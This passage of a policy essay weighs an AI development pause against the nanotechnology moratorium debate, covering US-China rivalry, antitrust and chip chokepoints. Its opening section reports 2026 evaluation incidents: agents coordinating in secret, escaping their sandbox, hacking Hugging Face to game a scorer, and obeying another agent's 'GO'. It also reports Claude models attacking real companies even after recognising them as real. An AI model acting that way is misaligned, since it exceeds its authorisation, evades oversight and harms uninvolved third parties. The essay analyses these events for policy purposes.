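The best-known attack began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck left messages for one another in a shared software store, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Of the exercises they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

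METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most had already obtained the right code by cheating. Some had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

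The damage was small for an attack of that size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible or had finished checking customer data. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had taken limited private data. The agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

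Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cases at the three organisations affected, and the table summarises each case. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

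| Model | What it did | Damage | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems and gave access to a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
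| An unreleased research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It had told Claude that there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. This explanation fits the third case and much of the second. It fits the first less well, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and attacked it anyway. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

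Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also hacked outside companies during tests, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta's case involved the same contractor as Anthropic's.

These events do not show that AI systems seek power. Anthropic found no run in which Claude pursued a goal of its own, and Greenblatt writes that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The models in both companies' tests had instructions to hack something and ran without safeguards that the companies apply to products. OpenAI has since found that its usual ChatGPT software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. As with the mice, researchers have demonstrated a hazard under severe conditions, and the risk in ordinary use is still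 uncertain. Unlike the mouse experiments, however, these tests harmed companies that had no part in them.

The independent evidence is also limited. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, although agents had been using such message boards since May. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the extent of the breach, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of both.

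One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Toxicologists who see damage at one dose can test a higher one, but nobody can safely test a much more capable swarm. Amodei's fear that such a swarm could soon take over much of the internet will therefore remain a forecast unless it happens.

### What extra time is for

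Amodei thinks that anyone who proposes a pause should say what people would do with the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or hacking, so slowing down to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

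Suppose a month of safety research on 2023 models produces one unit of useful knowledge, and a month of research on 2026 models produces five. A six-month pause then yields 6 units in 2023 and 30 in 2026. If companies and governments will accept only one pause, they should save it for 2026.

Some of what OpenAI learned in July supports him. One agent noted in its written reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face went beyond what the user had asked for, and it held back. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Researchers could hardly have discovered by studying GPT-4 that hundreds of agents would take orders from one another.

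But much of what went wrong in July had little to do with how advanced the models were. OpenAI already had a monitoring system that reads its models' reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had seen agents posting messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Anthropic and its contractor had not checked whether their test machines could reach the internet. In 2023, with the models they had then, companies could have set up rules for reporting warnings and checking contractors. The open letter asked for roughly this kind of work, in the form of shared safety protocols and outside audits.

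Researchers had also learned something from weak models before. OpenAI's report includes a boat-racing game from about ten years ago, in which an AI system kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. This is reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the system's designers did not intend, and OpenAI names it as a main cause of the July attack. So time in 2023 was probably less useful than time in 2026, but Amodei's comparison with bacteria makes it sound nearly useless. It is less certain that companies would have used a pause well, since they had three years to fix these weaknesses without one and did not.

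Amodei had given a different explanation in June 2026. He wrote that safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data, which were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible". This claim about politics helps to explain why nobody paused in 2023, but a pause that was politically impossible might still have been useful.

The answer to his question about extra time differs for each of the ETC Group's demands. Toxicologists in 2002 had plenty of powders to study, so a halt to new commercial production would have given them useful time. A halt to work on molecular manufacturing would have given researchers very little, because there was no machine to examine. Critics objected at the time that the April 2003 demand would have stopped the toxicologists too, unless they were exempted. A pause in AI training doesn't have this problem,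 because researchers can keep studying existing models.

### The cost of waiting for evidence

The usual reply to people who want to wait for evidence is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change its course easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

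Suppose that stopping a technology now would lose 10 units of benefit. If people wait and it turns out to be harmful, it will already have done 30 units of damage, and stopping it will cause a further loss of 40 units. If the chance that it is harmful is one in five, waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × (30 + 40) = 14 units, so stopping now is better. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 7 units, so waiting is better. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well at the start, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. He recommended making choices that people could easily reverse and constantly looking for signs of error, and did not conclude that society should halt new technologies early.

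AI has become far more expensive to stop since 2023. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter, ChatGPT was less than four months old. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors in November 2026, in the largest share offering on record, and they would probably lose money in a long halt. The ETC Group described a similar problem in 2010, when it wrote that governments had spent too much on nanotechnology to turn back.

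Wider use has also made the public more willing to slow AI down, which the dilemma leaves out. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it too slow. 80,000 Hours campaigns for such rules, and people who favour them may still oppose a halt. Even so, public opinion has moved in favour of restraint while money has made restraint harder.

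The grey goo scenario shows a risk of acting early on Collingridge's reasoning. A permanent ban on molecular manufacturing in 2000 would have done little economic harm, since no industry depended on the technology, but supporters would have justified the ban with a scenario that Drexler himself called obsolete in 2004. The temporary halt that the ETC Group proposed in 2003 would at least have let its supporters reconsider.

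### Who acted on the evidence

The companies responded to the 2026 attacks within days. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. OpenAI's pauses followed, and its staff are now expected to halt any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

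Members of Congress proposed a law just as quickly. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Four months later it was still in committee (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and came mainly from an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

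In the Senate, a resignation may have done more than the damage to prompt a safety bill. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan bill in September, and that unnamed sources said Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic had largely motivated it. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. After the midterm elections, Senator John Hickenlooper acknowledged in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything".

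Those elections may change matters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 and 290, so even a united party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. 80,000 Hours doubts that a strong AI law could get that many votes at today's level of concern. It is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports and kill switches, which would let training continue until something went wrong.

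## Whether competition rules out a halt

President Trump's main stated reason for refusing an AI slowdown is that the United States would lose its lead over China. The American government had foreign competitors in nanotechnology too, and it raised its spending on the field every year from 2000 to 2004. A country that stops alone loses markets, and perhaps military power, while its rivals carry on and the danger remains. If every country reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would be better off stopping together.

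### The nanotechnology funding race

*The Smaller the Better*, an article in Reason magazine opposing the moratorium, reported that the US National Science Foundation expected the world market for nanotechnology products to pass $1 trillion a year sometime between 2010 and 2015. Nearly half of that would come from new drugs and electronics. Roco, the head of the American programme, warned companies that it would be too late in five years if they did not enter the field at once.

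In 2005 Roco estimated what governments had been spending. The table gives his figures for the three biggest funders, in millions of dollars.

| | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 270 | 700 | 990 |
| Japan | 245 | 720 | 900 |
| Western Europe | 200 | 400 | 950 |

These figures are rough, because countries counted different things as nanotechnology. Estimates of American spending in 2003 range from about $710 million to $860 million. But the three clearly spent similar amounts, and their combined spending roughly quadrupled in four years. When the ETC Group first demanded a moratorium in 2002, Japan was spending about as much as the United States.

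The ETC Group addressed that demand to all governments at once, so in principle no country would have gained an advantage over another. But each would have had to trust the others to comply, and more than 30 others had programmes of their own.

The United States instead increased its commitment to nanotechnology in December 2003, when President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act made American world leadership one of the programme's aims and required outside experts to compare the country's position with other nations' every three years.

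However, the gains from leading in nanotechnology were mostly commercial. A country that stopped making new nanomaterials for two years would have lost some sales of coatings, sunscreen and car parts, and its companies might have struggled to win the customers back. People did not expect leading the market in nanomaterials to bring global dominance. Competition made a halt unattractive in 2003, but a country that stopped alone would have lost far less than people now expect a country to lose by falling behind in AI.

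### Whether a ban would have driven research underground

In February 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit research group that studied molecular manufacturing, replied to *The Big Down*. It agreed with much of what the ETC Group had written, including the need to share the benefits with poor countries. But in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), the center warned that trying to shut down molecular manufacturing worldwide would push the research underground and could create "a dangerous and unstable black market". It also objected that the ETC Group had lumped together very different technologies that each needed their own rules.

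Forbidden work can continue in secret only if somebody wants the product badly enough and can make it without attracting attention. A small laboratory could have made nanoparticles unnoticed, but the 2002 demand covered commercial production, and a company could hardly have sold them to sunscreen makers in secret. In the case of molecular manufacturing, many people would have wanted a desktop factory that could make almost anything, but nobody knew how to build one. A hidden group would have had to do many years of basic research without publishing its results or learning from anyone else's.

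The warning makes more sense for a ban that comes after the invention. Once one desktop factory existed, it could make the parts for another, and a black market would be hard to prevent. No such factory existed in 2003, so there was nothing to smuggle. The biologists' pause of 1974 also counts a little against the warning, since laboratories seem to have complied, though the pause was short and voluntary.

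AI falls between the two. Developers already know how to build very capable models, and many organisations want them. But a frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so it is harder to hide than work at a chemistry bench. Research on better algorithms needs much less equipment and would be more likely to continue in secret under a ban.

### The race to molecular manufacturing

Supporters of molecular manufacturing worried about an arms race, in which the first country to build the machines could produce weapons faster than anyone else. No such race is known to have taken place. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years, but by 2020 nobody had built an assembler, and no government was known to have a large programme to build one.

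The officials who controlled the funding did not believe the machines could be built. According to Reason, Roco called them "sci fi" and claimed that scientists agreed they could not exist. Smalley, the Nobel laureate at Rice, said they were "simply impossible to make". Drexler answered that living cells already build things molecule by molecule. The 2003 Act ordered a study of whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was feasible. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

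Governments competed over the powders and chips they expected to sell and ignored the machines their own advisers thought impossible. This weakens the claim that countries will race towards any technology with a large enough theoretical payoff. But it gives little reason to expect restraint on AI, because governments can see that AI models work and that investors will pay heavily for shares in the companies that make them.

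### How Washington and Beijing answered

Trump responded to Amodei's first essay the day after it appeared. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told journalists during a trip to Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he said "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would never happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, that the whole thing was "a hoax". Huang, whose company sells chips that buyers would need less urgently in a slowdown, has also dismissed the risks as overblown.

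Trump was claiming both that China would gain if America slowed down and that there is no serious danger. An agreement that bound China would address the first concern, but if there is no serious danger, there would be no reason to slow down even if China agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That seems to also rule out a binding treaty, so rivalry with China cannot be his only objection.

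China's response was also hostile, but for a different reason. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei had urged Washington to block Chinese purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, said the essay's true purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of the rules that govern the technology.

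The editorial is propaganda, but its interpretation of the essay has some basis. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that under this plan both countries would slow down and China would stay behind.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wants to keep the export controls because he thinks a slowdown is safe only while America is ahead. Anthropic had argued for them well before his essay. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their large advantage in computing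 power.

Some outsiders agree. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to allow more time for managing risks and to strengthen the country's negotiating position. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the government to prepare for it. 80,000 Hours also thinks stricter controls and better enforcement against chip smuggling would help the United States if it sought an AI treaty.

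The lead is small, however. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is *L* months, and American companies slow to a fraction *s* of their present speed while Chinese companies keep going at that speed. Then

time until China catches up = *L* / (1 − *s*).

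If American companies worked at half speed, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last 12 to 24 months. They would make only half as much progress in that time, so their models would be delayed by 6 to 12 months. At any reduced speed, the total delay before China catches up equals the lead, *L*. By Amodei's estimate, the extra year or two he hopes for would use up at least the whole lead, unless China slowed down too.

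This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is probably wrong. Amodei accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the models themselves. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, slower American progress gives them less to copy, and the American lead lasts longer than the formula suggests. For the same reason, better security against theft might help a slowdown as much as an agreement with Beijing would.

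Export controls also create a problem for Amodei's plan. They lengthen the lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they give China a reason to distrust any joint slowdown. He wants both. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

### The US-China dialogue

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November.

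In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed that the dialogue had been set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also creating a direct line on which either could warn the other of a serious AI incident.

Tensions over chips rose at the same time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, much as Amodei had urged, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported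 that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, and that China was threatening countermeasures over the chip rules.

Bessent then said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. An unwritten promise is easy to make, and neither side can readily check whether the other is keeping it.

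None of this is an agreement to slow down. ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require every country to test models before release, possibly through a world standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and he compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The dialogue is weaker than the second of these, since the governments plan to compare testing methods but have not promised to use them.

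Even so, the nanotechnology campaigners never reached this stage. No two governments are known to have opened talks about slowing nanotechnology or warning each other of accidents involving it.

### Agreements between rival companies

American companies also compete with one another, and the law limits what they can agree to. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an agreement to slow AI development could look like a plan to restrict output or innovation. It adds that existing exceptions, such as one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

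Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, disliked the idea. Stressing that this was his personal opinion, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

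OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former antitrust officials take a similar view. Their precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which the authorities said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. But it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models or when to release them. Two companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous behaviour in their agents, but they would run a much greater legal risk if they promised each other not to train a larger model before June.

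The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether existing law was enough. The Justice Department has a procedure that might help. Companies describe a planned agreement, and the department tells them whether it intends to challenge it.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to a halt than this argument might suggest. It restricts private agreements, so it would not stop Congress from imposing the same speed limit on every company. It also does not stop a company from slowing down alone. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model.

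### A two-country game

An example with invented numbers can show where the two sides of this argument disagree. Two countries each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one country gets from each combination of choices, and the other country faces the same situation.

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 4 | 0 |
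| This country races | 5 | 2 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If its rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paused. Friendly talks cannot change this, because even a country that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing.

Now suppose that a country that races alone may lose control of its own AI, and that this risk lowers the payoff from 5 to 3. Let *p* be the chance that the other country pauses. Then

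- pausing pays 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*;
- racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Pausing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. A country will pause if it trusts its rival this much and race otherwise. Talks can now make a difference, since they may raise each side's confidence in the other above two-thirds.

It does not take a very large risk to get from the first version to the second. Suppose winning the race is worth 5 to a country that keeps control and −5 to one that loses it. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing alone pays

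5(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 5 − 10*q*.

At *q* = 2% this is 4.8, and racing is still the better choice whatever the other country does. At *q* = 20% it is 3. Two governments with identical interests could therefore choose differently just because one thinks the danger is ten times as likely as the other does.

Trump's public statements fit the first version of the game, with a risk close to zero. Miotti's argument for a treaty fits the second, since he thinks AI could overpower the country that builds it. Amodei takes the danger seriously but believes a careful developer can avoid it, so he might put the risk at 20% for a reckless winner and 2% for a careful one. But if each country thinks it is the careful one, both will believe they are in the first version and will race.

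Checking can make a pause work even in the first version. Suppose both countries have agreed to pause and one considers cheating. If it escapes detection it gets 5, but if inspectors catch it, the other country resumes training and imposes sanctions, and the cheat gets only 1. With a detection chance of *d*, cheating pays

5(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 5 − 4*d*,

which is less than the 4 from honest pausing when *d* is above one in four. The inspectors could miss most violations and still deter them. They would have to do better if the punishment were weaker. If a caught cheat still got 3, the detection chance would have to be above one in two.

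The game leaves out several complications. The United States is ahead, so the two countries' payoffs differ, and a third country might race while both paused. The two could also slow down without stopping. If AI lets a country move far ahead before anyone catches it cheating, the punishment may come too late to matter.

The 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which Joy cited as a precedent, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States could tolerate cheating because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it gave up little by pausing alone. Few people in Washington or Beijing believe they would give up so little by pausing AI alone. Before signing anything, a government that shares Trump's view of the danger would need a good chance of detecting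 a secret training run, and that chance depends largely on whether it can find out who has the chips.

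## Whether there is a chokepoint to control

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers can provide, so whoever controls the supply also controls the activity that depends on it. Frontier AI has several, including advanced chips, nearly all of which come from a handful of companies. A government that wants to know who has these chips can start by asking the makers. Nanotechnology had no chokepoint in 2002, so a government enforcing the moratorium the ETC Group called for would have had to police laboratories and factories one at a time.

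### Nanoparticles from any laboratory

In 1951 the American chemist John Turkevich and two colleagues published a recipe for gold particles about 20 nanometres across. Students now follow it in class, bringing a weak solution of a gold salt to the boil and stirring in sodium citrate, a common food additive. The liquid turns red within minutes as the particles form.

Other particles needed different methods. Manufacturers burned a titanium compound to make titanium dioxide, ground minerals in mills, and struck an electric arc between graphite rods to make nanotubes. No machine or ingredient was common to all these methods, and ordinary chemical suppliers sold the ingredients to many other industries. An embargo on graphite, for example, would have hurt pencil makers without limiting the production of zinc oxide.

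Researchers needed special instruments to see what they had made, but many firms and universities owned them. The atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip, dates from 1986. By 2003 several companies sold one, often for around $100,000.

The ETC Group counted more than 140 companies making nanoparticles in April 2003, and there were far more research groups. Roco later estimated that about 60,000 people worldwide worked in nanotechnology in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2008. At ten people per group, that would be about 6,000 groups in 2000 and 40,000 in 2008.

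Molecular manufacturing would have been no easier to control, because nobody knew how to build an assembler or which tools it would take. The one concentrated branch of nanotechnology was chip making, which already worked below 100 nanometres with very expensive machines from a few suppliers. The campaigners were not trying to stop chip making, which is now the chokepoint for AI.

### The supply chain for AI chips

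An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a campaign group's guide to the industry, lists three wafer suppliers: Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan and Siltronic in Germany. A lithography machine then prints circuits on the wafer with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machines steer it with very smooth mirrors, which ASML buys only from Zeiss, in Germany. PauseAI puts the price of a machine at $200 million, and *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, puts it at $400 million. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

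TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, probably at only two or three plants. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and leads in the equipment that links them. Data centres are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, though only a few companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, can afford the largest.

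| Step | Frontier AI | Nanoparticles around 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Silicon wafers, mainly from three companies | Metal salts, graphite and other ordinary chemicals |
| Main tool | Lithography machines from ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Flasks, furnaces, mills and flames |
| Design | Mostly Nvidia | Published recipes |
| Manufacture | Mostly TSMC, with memory from three companies | More than 140 companies |
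| Where the work happens | Very large data centres | Thousands of laboratories, and factories in many industries |

PauseAI reports that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. Using them would stop production of new AI chips and of advanced phone chips, which come from some of the same processes, but the chips already in data centres would go on training models. PauseAI's conclusion that in some ways the pause button already exists is therefore too optimistic. The 2025 treaty proposal would instead have inspectors monitor chip production, which it describes as feasible because the supply chain is narrow and specialised. It predicts little disruption to other products because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips.

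### How many chips a frontier model takes

The time a training run takes is

training time = training compute / (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of that speed. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP,

- 100,000 chips need 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days;
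- 1,000 chips need 10²⁶ / (10³ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years.

Without a pause, an eight-year training run on a fairly small group of chips would be pointless, because the model would be long out of date by the time it was ready. During a ten-year pause, the run might be worthwhile, since frontier models would not have improved in the meantime. Inspectors would therefore have to look for groups of chips this small as well as enormous ones.

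Each chip must also share its results with all the others before the next step of training can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Developers therefore usually keep the chips close together, on very fast connections. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 average American homes.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the speed assumed above, the training run would have used at least 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

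### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper on how governments could stop frontier training for about ten years. Under their plan, which they call a hardwired pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models.

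During inference, when a model answers a question, a chip passes data forwards through the network. Training also requires the chip to work backwards from each error to calculate how every parameter should change, and then store the new values. An inference-only chip would restrict these additional operations. It could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

The strictest version builds an approved model's parameters into a chip's circuits, where nobody can change them. Fithian, Holliday and an economist colleague write in Mint that such chips exist, but that few companies want them because models go out of date so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback.

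A separate inference chip makes some commercial sense. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) points out that generating text takes little arithmetic and a great deal of memory, while mainstream AI chips offer the reverse. A manufacturer could therefore leave out much of the arithmetic capacity that training depends on and still serve customers well. It could not leave out too much, because a model needs heavy arithmetic to process a long question before it starts generating an answer.

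Researchers had raised the idea before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asked whether anyone could make secure chips of this kind that would let people everywhere keep using safe AI systems during a moratorium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated their feasibility as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years. It warned that owners could probably repurpose some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Future chips would have to be designed to perform poorly at training.

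Reinforcement learning is a particular problem for the plan because much of its computing is inference, used to have the model attempt tasks. Someone evading the restrictions could run these attempts on many inference-only chips and use a few hidden training chips to update the model. Restricting only the training operations would not prevent this, but a chip that ran only approved models would, since each update creates a new, unapproved model.

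The plan's supporters write in Mint that it might last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. This method would work poorly for a much shorter pause. If the new chips took up to four years to develop and the old ones stayed in use for several more, a five-year pause might end before the hardware had changed.

Countries could let some research continue in what the Mint article calls scientific preserves. These would be under international control, and researchers there would use training-capable chips for work they had declared in advance. Everyone else would have to use approved models, whose developers could become monopolists. The article accepts that governments would need to stop these developers from exploiting customers. Otherwise, a hardwired pause would give the leading companies the protection from competition that critics already accuse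 them of wanting.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can check that the other is complying. If China refused, a coalition could slow its AI industry by withholding equipment, but Fithian thinks it would be much harder to impose a pause on a superpower than to agree on one. The same would be true if the United States refused, and it could eventually make the equipment it had bought from ASML. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but the full ten-year pause depends on both countries.

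### Limiting the chips or limiting their use

The treaty proposed in 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, relies on compute limits. Companies could still buy chips capable of training a frontier model, provided inspectors could verify that nobody was using them to exceed the limit. Article VI of the draft allows chip sales between members by default but is stricter about the machines that make chips. Chips last only a few years, but a country that acquired a whole chip industry and then left the treaty could keep making them.

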